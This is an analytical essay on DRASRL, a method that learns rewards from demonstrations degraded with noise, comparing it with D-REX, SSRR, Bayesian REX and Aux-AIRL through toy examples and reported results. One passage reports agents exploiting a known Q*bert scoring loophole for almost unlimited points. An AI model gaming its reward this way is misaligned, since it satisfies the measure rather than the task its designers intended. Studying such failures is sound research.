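In the corridor they are fatal. A clone of the perfect walker goes forward with probability 1 − e/2 at noise level e, so its expected return is (1 − e/2)¹⁰. The table applies this formula to three equal increases in noise. (These figures are a calculation for the toy corridor, not a result from Li and colleagues.)

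| Increase in noise | Policy distance | Return before | Return after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.401 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.107 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 |

The same distance corresponds to a loss more than a hundred times as large at the top of the table as at the bottom. The first increases in noise cause large losses because they ruin walks that would have succeeded. By noise level 0.8, almost every walk fails anyway, so more noise adds little loss.

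If returns fall as noise increases, and the gap between any two returns is proportional to the difference in noise, then the return is a linear function of the noise level. The best straight line through the corridor's returns at eleven evenly spaced noise levels has an R² of 0.69 and predicts negative returns above a noise level of about 0.77. SSRR's sigmoid could fit these returns much better because one of its tails closely resembles this kind of decay.

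Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.812 for D-REX is probably relevant to DRASRL too. Their noise levels were evenly spaced, so if they took D-REX to assume evenly spaced returns, as their theorem suggests, they were also testing whether return changes linearly with noise. The fit was fairly good on average but varied a lot between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

The premise is even less accurate for individual trajectories, which are the reward network's inputs. Two trajectories from the same noise level have a distance of 0. In the corridor at noise level 0.1, however, 48% of such pairs contain one successful walk and one failed walk, whose true returns differ by 1.

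### One number for both rank and distance

DRASRL gets both its rankings and its distances from noise levels. The trajectory with the lower noise level ranks higher, and the difference between the two levels determines the distance, so neither label adds a new observation of the demonstrator.

Suppose two demonstrators always walk to the end of the corridor, one because reaching the goal is worth 1 and the other because each "forward" is worth 0.1, which it keeps even if it leaves early. Their demonstrations are identical, so DRASRL would produce the same clone, the same noisy trajectories and the same labels for both. But raising the noise from 0 to 0.1 lowers the first demonstrator's true reward by 0.401 and the second's by 0.238, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers them by 0.0035 and 0.027. The policy distance is 0.05 for both increases in noise, so it can't be proportional to both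 demonstrators' reductions in reward.

Scores from the demonstrators would separate the two rewards, because a walk that leaves after nine steps is worth 0 to one demonstrator and 0.9 to the other. DRASRL's distances can't separate them, so any reduction in ambiguity they achieve comes from an assumption about how noise affects returns. D-REX's rankings also depend on an assumption, that more noise is worse, but DRASRL's is stronger because it specifies the relative sizes of the gaps in return as well as their direction.

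### When a rough assumption helps

Training has to select some reward, and with D-REX the sizes of the rewards depend partly on weight decay and on when training stops. DRASRL's premise can be useful without being exactly true if it leads to a better choice of reward than those two factors do.

In the two-weight example, suppose the first weight is 1.8 times the second and the learner assumes a ratio of 2. The agent then makes mistakes only when a trade-off falls between 1.8 and 2, and those mistakes reduce the true reward only slightly. The assumption is a clear improvement if the ranking loss alone would have produced a ratio of 9, but does slight harm if it would have produced 1.8. Whether the assumption helps therefore depends on which reward training would otherwise have selected, not on how many rewards the ranking leaves open.

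The premise is most plausible when each mistake lowers the return by about the same amount and the agent can recover from it. If "off" in the corridor only wasted a step and each of ten "forward" actions earned 0.1, the expected return would be 1 − e/2, and every increase of 0.1 in the noise would lower it by 0.05. Brown and colleagues need a similar simplification to derive their straight-line result for wrong actions. They assume that the states an agent visits are independent of each other, and acknowledge that this ignores compounding errors.

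*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) describes two ways in which real tasks can depart from this pattern. Random actions do little harm while a robot is idle but a lot while it is manoeuvring. Adding noise also only moves a policy towards random behaviour, so it gives no examples of policies that are worse than random, such as one that makes a cheetah robot run backwards when it should run forwards. A policy optimiser may try such behaviour, and the distances between noise levels do not show how bad it is.

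They tried degrading policies in other ways, such as training on fewer demonstrations or penalising large network weights, but these methods have their own problems. In one case, the policy performed well with a penalty strength of 1 or 100 but acted randomly at 10, so penalty strength didn't even rank the policies correctly.

More accurate gaps improve the policy only if they change which policy is best. They can't change it in the ordinary corridor once the full walk ranks first, but they can when outcomes are uncertain or when the agent has to trade one feature against another in ways the ranked trajectories don't cover.

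### Why DRASRL does not regress on distance

The most direct way to use the premise would be to train the reward network to reproduce the distances. Li and colleagues consider this loss for a pair of trajectories:

(|R̂_i − R̂_j| − β × distance)²

R̂_i and R̂_j are the predicted returns, and β converts policy distance into units of return. Li and colleagues reject this approach because they see no reliable way, in theory or by experiment, to find a β that makes reward learning efficient.

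The scale of the rewards doesn't affect an ideal optimiser, but it can matter in practice. For example, the squashing that Li and colleagues apply to Atari rewards would make large rewards almost indistinguishable. Letting the network learn β wouldn't solve the problem on its own, because β = 0 and a reward of zero everywhere would fit perfectly. SSRR doesn't need β because its curve is already in the units of the initial reward.

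In the corridor, no single β would work, because the loss is not proportional to the difference in noise level. Matching the loss between noise levels 0 and 0.1 requires a β of about 8, while matching the loss between 0.8 and 0.9 requires about 0.07.

The absolute value in the loss creates another ambiguity. Reversing the sign of every reward leaves the absolute gaps unchanged, so a reward of −1 at the goal fits as well as a reward of 1. A method based on these distances still needs the ranking to determine which sign is correct.

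DRASRL keeps the ranking loss and uses the distances less directly, as soft labels in a contrastive loss that trains the network to give similar features to trajectories with similar noise levels.

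## How a loss on the representation could narrow the set of rewards

DRASRL applies its distance loss to the reward network's features, not to the rewards the network predicts from them. The loss can therefore reduce reward ambiguity only if the arrangement of those features limits which rewards the network can produce.

### From a piece of trajectory to a reward

Earlier methods such as D-REX score each step of a trajectory separately. Li and colleagues instead cut trajectories into short pieces, called sub-trajectories, and let the reward for each step depend on the rest of the piece.

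Two small networks, one for states and one for actions, first turn every state and action into vectors of the same length, so a piece of K steps gives 2K vectors. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, then updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all of them. The mixture includes later steps, so a step's features reflect what follows it as well as what came before. Joining the updated state and action vectors of step i gives its features x_i, and the reward is

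r_i = ω·x_i

The weights ω, called the reward head, are the same for every step. For the robots, the pieces are five steps long and contain only states. For the Atari games, they contain 20 states and actions, and a convolutional network first extracts features from the screen images.

Context helps when a single observation leaves out something important, which is one reason Li and colleagues give for using it. But it also adds ambiguity, because the ranking loss depends only on each piece's total reward. If the reward depended on the current state alone, a state would need the same reward in every piece that contains it. With context, the network can divide each total among the steps in many ways. For example, a total of 1 over five steps could be 0.2 per step, or 1 on the last step and 0 on the others. The policy optimiser receives the rewards one at a time, so it may learn differently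 from these two divisions.

### Soft labels

The distance loss adapts contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar features. The standard InfoNCE loss, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), compares an example, the anchor, with one related "positive" and many unrelated "negatives". If the anchor is a crop of a photograph, the positive might be another crop of the same photograph. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training as increasing the anchor's similarity to the positive and decreasing its similarity to the negatives.

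Noise levels are continuous, so they don't divide clearly into positives and negatives. A policy with noise level 0.05 acts almost like the noiseless clone, so it shouldn't count as a negative to the same degree as a policy with noise level 0.95. *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with age in brain imaging, and one of its remedies is to weight each scan by its similarity to the anchor. *Contrastive Learning with Continuous Proxy Meta-Data for 3D MRI Classification* (2021) had already used weights that shrink as the difference in age grows. If the weights shrink so fast that only scans with identical ages count, the loss becomes InfoNCE.

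DRASRL's weights, or soft labels, are 1 minus the distance between the policies. The loss for one anchor is

L_d = −Σ w_n log p_n, where p_n = exp(X·X_n/ρ) / Σ exp(X·X_l/ρ)

X is the vector formed by joining the features of all the anchor's steps, and X_n is the corresponding vector for the n-th piece in the comparison. The sum in the denominator runs over all these pieces. The temperature ρ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the shares p_n, which add up to 1. For a given anchor, the loss is lowest when each share equals w_n divided by the sum of the weights. Training raises a piece's similarity to the anchor when its share is below this target and lowers it when its share is above.

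Suppose actions are continuous and the comparison contains one piece from each of the noise levels 0, 0.5 and 1. For an anchor at level 0, the soft labels are 1, 0.5 and 0, which normalise to 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

| Anchor's noise level | Target share for level 0 | Target share for level 0.5 | Target share for level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

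With hard labels, each anchor's own level would have a target of 1 and the others 0. The soft labels show that level 0.5 lies between the other two, but not which end is better. For an anchor at level 0.5, the noiseless and random policies have the same target, and swapping levels 0 and 1 throughout leaves the table unchanged, so the ranking loss has to supply that information.

The targets are much flatter with the 20 levels that Li and colleagues use for the robots. For an anchor at level 0, they fall from 9.5% for the same level to 0.5% for level 0.95. For an anchor at level 0.5, they only range from 6.7% to 3.3%, so the loss does little to separate the levels when the anchor is near the middle.

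The targets also depend on the number of actions when actions are discrete. In the corridor, a random policy goes forward half the time, so its distance from the noiseless clone is 0.5 instead of 1. The targets from level 0 are then 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

### Adding the ranking and training the network

The ranking loss L_r is the one from D-REX, applied to the predicted returns of the pieces. To stabilise training, Li and colleagues leave out pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, as D-REX does for the robots. This removes 85 of the 190 possible pairs of levels. Only the distance loss compares the levels in the removed pairs directly, and it doesn't indicate which level is better.

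The full training objective is

L(θ, ω) = L_d(θ) + λL_r(θ, ω)

where θ stands for the weights of the network that computes the features. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.1, except on Seaquest, where it is 0.01. Taken literally, these formulas give the ranking little influence on the features. A network that guesses every ranking has a ranking loss of 0.69, so perfect rankings lower the total by at most 0.07. With one piece per level, matching the soft labels exactly would lower it by about 1.8 for an anchor at level 0 and 0.3 for one at level 0.5.

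Once the noisy trajectories exist, the paper's pseudocode trains the network as follows.

1. Give each noise level a queue and fill it with pieces of its trajectories.
2. Draw a new piece from one level, compute the combined loss between it and the pieces in all the queues, and update the network.
3. Put the new piece in its level's queue and remove the oldest one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every level, and repeat the whole cycle for a fixed number of iterations.

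The queues come from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), where they let a network compare an image with many more images than fit in one training batch. The paper's queues store features already computed, and a slowly changing copy of the network keeps them consistent. DRASRL's queues store the pieces themselves, so the current network can recompute their features.

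The paper's main text describes a different loop, in which training draws one piece from each queue, compares the pieces, and replaces them with pieces from new runs of the noisy policies. This version would need access to the environment throughout reward learning. The experiments fit the pseudocode better, because Li and colleagues report generating a fixed number of trajectories per level.

### From ordered features to fewer rewards

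Li and colleagues argue that the distance loss gives the features a structure that leads to better generalisation. As evidence, they plot the features of 200 pieces per noise level with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close. The points are arranged in order of noise when the distance loss is used and scattered when it is not.

The plot shows that the distance loss organised the features as intended, but not that it narrowed the set of rewards. The head ω appears only in the ranking loss, so once the features are fixed, the distance loss is the same for every head.

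For example, suppose the features for noise levels 0, 0.5 and 1 lie on a circle at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, with coordinates (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). With a temperature of 0.42, these features match the soft labels closely. The shares from level 0.5 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and those from level 0 are 63%, 31% and 6%. Different heads turn the same features into the following rewards.

| Head | Reward at level 0 | Reward at level 0.5 | Reward at level 1 |
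|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 0.4) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The ranking rules out the last head but allows the other three. Under the first, the two reward gaps are equal, as DRASRL's proportionality premise requires. Under the third, the second gap is about 60 times as large as the first. The features are perfectly ordered in both cases, but they don't determine the sizes of the gaps.

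Features on a straight line would be more restrictive. If the three levels were equally spaced along a line, every head would predict equally spaced rewards, and the features would enforce the premise. This is the most favourable case for DRASRL's claim, but even here the network can escape the restriction by adding one more feature. (The argument that follows is our own and does not come from Li and colleagues.)

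1. Take any features with a low distance loss, and any reward function R with values between −1 and 1.
2. Add one feature equal to 0.001 × R.
3. Give this feature a weight of 1,000 in the head and all the others a weight of 0.

The network now predicts exactly R. The extra feature changes the inner product of two five-step pieces by at most 5 × 0.001², or 0.000005. With a temperature of 1, each share changes by at most about 0.001% of its value, so the distance loss is practically unchanged. A smaller factor would reduce the change further.

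The ranking loss depends only on the predicted rewards, so with the extra feature it can take the same value for R as it would without a distance loss. The distance loss therefore excludes no reward if the encoder (the part of the network that computes the features) is flexible enough and the head's weights are unbounded. In the corridor, for example, the tiny feature could encode a reward of 1 at the goal or a reward of 0.1 for every "forward".

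Multi-task learning has a similar result. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied networks in which tasks share a set of features but each task has its own output layer. For linear regression, they proved that a network with at least as many shared features as tasks can solve every task exactly as it would alone. The tasks then don't affect each other, so the designer has to limit the shared features to make one task influence another. DRASRL differs because its distance loss acts directly on all the features, so the extra feature has to be tiny.

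### A preference among rewards

One good reply is that real training would never find this solution. The head would need a weight of 1,000, which weight decay discourages, and training is short. Li and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which usually changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per update. For the robots the learning rate is 0.0001, so over 150 iterations a weight can move by about 0.015, or by about 0.3 if each iteration makes one update per noise level.

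Training therefore favours rewards that a head with ordinary weights can compute from the larger features, and the distance loss influences which features are large. The distance loss thus affects which reward training selects from the feasible set, but it leaves the set unchanged. A constraint would remove a reward from the set by giving a high loss to every network that predicts it. Here, a reward that training disfavours still has an equally low loss, and longer training, a wider network or different starting weights might reach it.

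Such a preference among rewards can still improve the policy if it favours good ones. For example, if random actions mainly slow a robot down, its speed indicates the noise level. The distance loss may then make speed a prominent feature, which would make a reward for running fast easy to learn.

But random actions also make a robot's movements jerky. If jerkiness becomes the prominent feature, the head can satisfy the ranking by rewarding smooth movement, and a robot that stands still will score well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) discusses networks that rely on one feature even though another predicts the answer equally well or better. It attributes this partly to how available a feature is to the network, and finds that the bias toward available features is stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones and grows with depth.

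A smaller network would make the distance loss more restrictive. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, treats shared features as a channel with limited capacity. The information they provide about each task's labels, summed over tasks, can't exceed this capacity plus the redundancy among the labels. For example, one bit can answer two yes-or-no questions if the answers always agree, but the two tasks have to share that bit if the answers are unrelated. Khan also notes that features reserved for a single task can prevent interference between tasks, which is what the tiny extra feature does.

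DRASRL's two kinds of label are highly redundant because both come from noise levels. A network with little capacity could reduce both losses by estimating the noise level and discarding everything else. This would narrow the set of rewards to those that depend on how little noise the behaviour appears to contain, and a policy trained on such a reward may copy the clone.

Sharing a representation between two tasks doesn't always help, even when capacity is limited and the tasks are closely related. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, two regression tasks had nearly the same solution but differently distributed inputs. Training on both made results on the first task worse until the second task had enough data.

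### Freezing the features

Freezing the features before fitting the head restricts the reward to a weighted sum of those features. DRASRL trains its features and head together, so the ranking loss can still change the features.

The constraint's contribution depends on where the features come from. *SIRL* (2023) trains features on people's judgements of which trajectories are similar, then uses those features to learn different people's rewards from their preferences. The similarity judgements are new evidence about what people consider relevant, whereas DRASRL calculates similarity from noise levels.

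Freezing the features can also exclude rewards that the learner needs. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) compared frozen and trainable features in several reward-learning methods. Its own method worked best with frozen features. The multi-task methods it compared against did about equally well with either kind when given five to ten preference queries, but did better with trainable features when given more data.

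### Measuring what remains in Bayesian REX

Bayesian REX, an extension of T-REX, makes it possible to measure some of the ambiguity that remains after the features have been trained. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, first train a network to compute 64 features from the screen of an Atari game. They combine the T-REX ranking loss with four auxiliary losses, which train the features to support the following tasks:

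- predicting the action taken between two consecutive states
- predicting the features of the next state from the current features and action
- predicting how many steps separate two states in a demonstration
- reconstructing the screen image

They use these losses because features trained on a few rankings alone may overfit and miss information that the true reward depends on. Like DRASRL's, these losses act on the representation, but they don't involve distances between policies.

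Brown and colleagues then freeze the features, so that the reward is w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the feature vector of state s. They draw many samples of w using Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step proposes a small random change to w and rescales the result to length 1. If the new w makes the rankings more probable, the method accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new w with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. Over many steps, the samples represent the posterior, a distribution that weights each reward by how probable it makes the rankings.

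This sampling is fast because the network processes each demonstration only once, and scoring a new w then requires only the demonstrations' feature totals. A laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes, using the 66 pairs among 12 ranked demonstrations. Standard Bayesian IRL, which has to train a policy for every proposed reward, took more than ten hours to generate a single sample on a graphics processor.

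If the length of w is fixed, the head cannot enlarge a tiny feature. A reward stored at a thousandth of its size would stay that small, so it would predict near-ties and fit the rankings poorly. But the posterior then depends on the scale of the features, because a large feature needs little weight to produce a large gap in return.

Brown and colleagues first tested the method on small grids, where they gave it the right features. With random trajectories ranked by true return, the average loss in return fell from 1.779 with two trajectories to 0.006 with 20. With only optimal demonstrations, each ranked above random behaviour, the loss fell from 0.051 with two demonstrations to 0.034 with 20 and did not change with 30. Bayesian IRL reached 0.006 with the same optimal demonstrations, so having the right features was not enough for the method to reach that loss when all the comparisons were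 of the same kind.

On the Atari games, they trained policies on the average of the sampled rewards and compared three ways of training the features.

| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking loss only | Auxiliary losses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,816.7 | 180.4 | 5,504.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 389.9 | 360.1 | 390.7 |
| Enduro | 84 | 472.7 | 0 | 487.7 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675.3 | 674.0 | 734.7 |
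| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482.0 | 391.2 | 1,118.8 |

(The paper's tables disagree about which scores belong to the average reward and which to the single most probable one. The "Both" column follows the main results. If the other two columns were mislabelled, their figures would change too little to affect the overall picture.)

The auxiliary losses clearly helped on Beam Rider, helped a little on Seaquest and hurt on Space Invaders. On Breakout and Enduro they made almost no difference. On their own, they produced much worse policies than the ranking loss on three of the five games, including Enduro, where the policy scored 0. With both kinds of loss, Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration on every game and beat T-REX on three of the five.

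The Enduro results also show how much the remaining ambiguity can affect a policy's score. The policy trained on the average reward scored 487.7, while the one trained on the most probable reward scored 135.0. Both rewards used the same features and came from the same rankings. Some of the difference in scores may be due to chance in policy training.

The samples also give a range of predicted returns for any policy. Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that does nothing and policies partly trained on the true score. The table gives each policy's mean prediction and 5th percentile, the value that 95% of its predictions exceed.

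| Game | Policy | Mean prediction | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Most trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Most trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Most trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The mean prediction favours doing nothing in all three games. On Beam Rider and Breakout, the low 5th percentile shows that the sampled rewards differ on this policy, so the designer has reason not to trust the mean. With a single fitted reward, such as DRASRL's, the designer would have no such evidence.

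On Seaquest, the 5th percentile also favours doing nothing. The idle policy survives for 99,994 steps, so its mean prediction is about 0.025 per step, the same as for the most trained policy. The average reward therefore measures little more than the number of steps survived.

One of Brown and colleagues' assumptions may have contributed to this. They accept only rewards that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a return of at least zero, on the grounds that this just shifts the range of returns. But when episodes differ in length, as in the corridor, an upward shift favours survival.

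Adding one ranked recording of the idle policy and sampling again lowered the mean prediction for that policy on Seaquest from 2,471.6 to −321.7. The new comparison ruled out rewards that the features and the original rankings had allowed. Brown and colleagues caution that their bounds depend on good features and accurate preferences, and they do not settle how to detect when the features are missing something relevant to the true reward.

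## What the experiments with noise-ranked demonstrations show

A loss that steers training towards some rewards is useful only if those rewards produce better policies, so DRASRL's third argument depends on experiments. Li and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games and on two robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. To create demonstrators, they trained agents on the true reward and stopped the training early. They used one demonstration for HalfCheetah, four for Hopper, and ten for each Atari game.

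After fitting a reward, the researchers trained policies on it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They ran the training three times per task, changing only the random seed, and averaged the true returns. For the games, they hid the on-screen score from the reward network, because networks otherwise tend to base the reward on the score instead of the play.

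The reward used to train the robots' policies also included the effort penalty mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues set it to the default in OpenAI Gym, the software library that supplies the tasks. Gym's own reward functions for these robots include the same penalty, so the policies trained on a learned reward plus one known piece of the true reward. The penalty probably doesn't explain differences between methods, since all of them seem to have been trained with the same procedure.

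### The returns and the 95% gain

| Task | Best demonstration | DRASRL | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,129 | 4,956 ± 700 | 1,991 ± 734 | 1,724 ± 401 |
| Hopper | 1,319 | 2,073 ± 354 | 1,477 ± 584 | 1,316 ± 82 |
| Beam Rider | 1,092 | 6,157 ± 792 | – | 4,675 ± 1,678 |
| Breakout | 230 | 262 ± 149 | – | 234 ± 157 |
| Pong | 20 | 17.8 ± 5.9 | – | 1.3 ± 14.0 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 125,903 ± 47,856 | – | 21,934 ± 8,230 |
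| Seaquest | 780 | 995 ± 97 | – | 773 ± 26 |
| Space Invaders | 880 | 1,641 ± 664 | – | 806 ± 189 |

DRASRL had the highest average score of the reward-learning methods on every task, and it beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. Li and colleagues report no Atari scores for SSRR because they could not get meaningful results from it there. They suspect that its adversarial first step caused the problem.

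In the abstract, Li and colleagues report a 95% improvement on the MuJoCo tasks without naming the baseline. The figure is probably the mean of DRASRL's gains over SSRR, which are 149% on HalfCheetah and 40% on Hopper. In the introduction, however, they attribute the 95% to HalfCheetah alone, and no comparison in their results gives that number for HalfCheetah.

D-REX's original scores on Hopper and Beam Rider match or exceed DRASRL's. But Brown and colleagues reported the best of three runs and used different demonstrations, so the D-REX averages in the table are a fairer baseline.

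Their control, a constant reward of 1 per step, scored 5,584 on Beam Rider, fairly close to DRASRL's 6,157. It did much worse on Seaquest and Space Invaders, so DRASRL's results on those two games are better evidence that its reward reflects the task. DRASRL was not tested on Enduro, where the constant reward also failed.

### What the distance loss adds

DRASRL differs from D-REX in both its network and its loss. To separate the effects of these two differences, Li and colleagues trained a version with the transformer and the ranking loss but no distance loss.

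| Task | Without the distance loss | With the distance loss | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,898 ± 64 | 4,960 ± 700 | +161% |
| Hopper | 1,421 ± 36 | 2,073 ± 354 | +46% |
| Beam Rider | 5,321 ± 878 | 6,157 ± 792 | +16% |
| Breakout | 261 ± 200 | 262 ± 149 | 0% |
| Pong | 19.8 ± 2.0 | 17.8 ± 5.9 | −10% |
| Q\*bert | 45,284 ± 5,401 | 125,903 ± 47,856 | +178% |
| Seaquest | 818 ± 12 | 995 ± 97 | +22% |
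| Space Invaders | 1,388 ± 392 | 1,641 ± 664 | +18% |

The HalfCheetah result is the best evidence for the distance loss. The larger gain on Q\*bert is much weaker evidence, because DRASRL and D-REX both found a known loophole there that gives almost unlimited points. A higher score mostly means that the agent exploited the loophole more.

Li and colleagues don't explain what the ± figures are. In a rough t-test with only three seeds, the difference between two means has to be about 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the figures are standard deviations over the seeds, the ratio is 7.5 for HalfCheetah, 3.2 for Hopper, 3.1 for Seaquest, 2.9 for Q\*bert, and below 1.3 for the other four tasks. If they are standard errors, HalfCheetah only just passes, at 4.4, and no other task gets above 1.9. HalfCheetah is therefore the only task where the experiment comes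 close to establishing that the distance loss helped. The loss may have helped on the others too, since three seeds are too few to detect a moderate improvement.

The true uncertainty may be larger, because the three seeds apply to policy training and it isn't clear whether Li and colleagues also generated new noisy trajectories and fitted a new reward for each seed. Chen and colleagues found that the results of both SSRR and D-REX depended heavily on which noisy trajectories they generated, so they made five sets for each method of generating them.

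### The transformer and the length of context

DRASRL without the distance loss still beat D-REX on every task. Li and colleagues credit the transformer, but on the games their network also takes the agent's actions as input, which D-REX's reward does not. These two changes matter most on Pong, where they raised the average score from 1.3 to 19.8, and on Space Invaders, where they account for about 70% of DRASRL's lead over D-REX. They matter little on the robot tasks, where the distance loss accounts for about 95% of the lead on HalfCheetah and 86% on Hopper.

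The number of steps that the network sees at once also affects the results.

| Task | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,923 ± 1,054 | 4,956 ± 700 | 2,884 ± 657 |
| Space Invaders | 734 ± 270 | 1,079 ± 388 | 1,282 ± 674 |

With only one step, and so no context, the HalfCheetah policy still earned twice as much as the version with five steps and no distance loss. Most of the gain on HalfCheetah therefore doesn't depend on context. On Space Invaders, longer contexts had higher averages, and the main experiment used 20 steps.

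Li and colleagues attribute the drop at ten steps on HalfCheetah to overfitting. This is a practical problem because someone who doesn't know the true reward can't compare true returns to find that five steps work better than ten. Li and colleagues also set the temperature of the distance loss to 0.1 on Beam Rider and Space Invaders and to 1 on the other tasks. They don't explain how they chose these settings. If they used true returns to choose them, a user without access to those returns should expect worse results.

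### Feature plots coloured by noise

The t-SNE plot described earlier isn't independent evidence for the distance loss, because its colours show the same noise levels that the loss used as training labels.

The plot would look just as tidy if noise were unrelated to the reward. For the walker who always leaves the corridor at the eighth step, noise slightly raises the true return, but the distance loss would still arrange the features by noise level. Li and colleagues describe the pieces as ordered by "performance or levels of injected noise", but the plot shows only the noise levels.

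Colouring the points by true return within a single noise level would be a more independent test. In the corridor, about 60% of the perfect walker's clones reach the goal at noise level 0.1. The distance loss treats all these walks alike, so features that separated successes from failures would contain information missing from the labels.

### Changing the shape of the curve

The Aux-AIRL study tests more directly whether the sizes of the gaps matter. Cui and colleagues examined SSRR, which trains a reward to match a curve of return against noise, and changed only the curve. Their demonstrations had returns of 1,085 on HalfCheetah and 1,130 on Hopper.

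The first ablation removed the curve, so the new reward had to match the returns predicted by SSRR's initial reward. The policies did worse than the demonstrations in all three runs on each robot, with returns between −334 and −248 on HalfCheetah and between 1,007 and 1,024 on Hopper. SSRR therefore needs the noise information to outperform the demonstrator.

They then replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, a quadratic or an exponential. To isolate the effect of the shape, they trained the initial reward and policy once, generated a single set of noisy trajectories, and changed only the target. In one version they fitted each curve to the initial reward, as SSRR does. In another, tried only on HalfCheetah, they picked the curves by hand without looking at the initial reward. The table gives average true returns over three runs.

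| Target curve | Hopper, fitted | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (SSRR's choice) | 1,917 | 1,149 | 3,376 |
| Linear | 2,447 | 821 | 4,947 |
| Quadratic | 1,630 | 775 | 2,521 |
| Exponential | 2,529 | 476 | 2,046 |

On Hopper, all four fitted curves beat the demonstrations on average, and the linear and exponential curves did better than the sigmoid. On HalfCheetah, only the fitted sigmoid beat the demonstrations, and only narrowly. Every hand-picked curve outperformed its fitted counterpart on HalfCheetah, which suggests that fitting a curve to the initial reward can worsen results by passing on that reward's errors.

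The hand-picked line sets the target return to 1 minus the noise level, so the gap between two target returns is exactly the difference in noise. This is DRASRL's premise, used as a direct regression target with the scaling factor β set to 1. Li and colleagues rejected such regression because β is hard to choose, but this arbitrary choice gave a return of 4,947 on HalfCheetah, almost the same as DRASRL's 4,956, without a transformer or a contrastive loss. The two studies used different demonstrations and noisy trajectories, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, DRASRL's most impressive result may not require its more complicated loss.

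### Is it enough that noisier is worse?

Cui and colleagues conclude that the exact shape of the curve isn't critical. They suggest that SSRR and D-REX outperform their demonstrators mainly because both make the reward fall as noise increases, while the initial adversarial reward can extrapolate in any direction.

Aux-AIRL is a simpler method built on this idea. It replaces SSRR's four optimisation steps with one round of adversarial training. An extra loss splits noisy versions of the learner's policy at a fixed noise level and trains the reward to score those below that level higher than those above it, without otherwise using the amount of noise. Aux-AIRL achieved returns of 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for the same adversarial method without the extra loss. It also outperformed that method on Hopper when given one, two or three demonstrations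 instead of four.

These results support the hypothesis as an explanation of how a policy can outperform its demonstrator, but they don't explain the largest gains. On HalfCheetah, D-REX, DRASRL without its distance loss, and Aux-AIRL all train the reward to score noisier behaviour lower, and they achieved returns between 1,724 and 2,192. DRASRL and the hand-picked line achieved more than twice as much, so something besides the direction of the reward seems to help on this task.

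Better-sized gaps could be the reason. All four hand-picked curves start at 1 and fall to about 0, but at a noise level of 0.5 the linear target is 0.5, the quadratic 0.25, the sigmoid 0.15 and the exponential 0.08. The average returns differ, but the individual runs overlap. The worst linear run returned 3,919, which is less than the best quadratic run's 4,073. Cui and colleagues also suggested that the reward needs to drop steeply when noise is added, but the linear target has the gentlest initial drop of the four and did best.

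Alternatively, any target with a fixed scale may give PPO or a similar algorithm a steadier reward to optimise, even if the gaps are wrong. Li and colleagues did not try soft labels with a different spacing, so their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Both robot tasks are also unusually favourable to these methods. Cui and colleagues point out that the goal in both is to run faster, which makes extrapolation easy.

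### Accurate rewards and poor policies

The natural explanation for DRASRL's better policies would be a more accurate reward. Li and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and true returns, which is 1 when predicted returns increase exactly linearly with true returns. They used the training trajectories and 100 unseen ones, most of which were better than any in the training data.

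| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Hopper correlation | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRASRL | 0.989 | 4,956 | 0.884 | 2,073 |
| SSRR | 0.986 | 1,991 | 0.822 | 1,477 |
| D-REX | 0.900 | 1,724 | 0.412 | 1,316 |

The methods rank in the same order by correlation and by return. But on HalfCheetah, an increase in correlation from 0.900 to 0.986 goes with only 267 more points of return, while DRASRL's further increase of 0.003 goes with 2,965 more. Correlation therefore barely reflects whatever makes DRASRL's reward better to train on.

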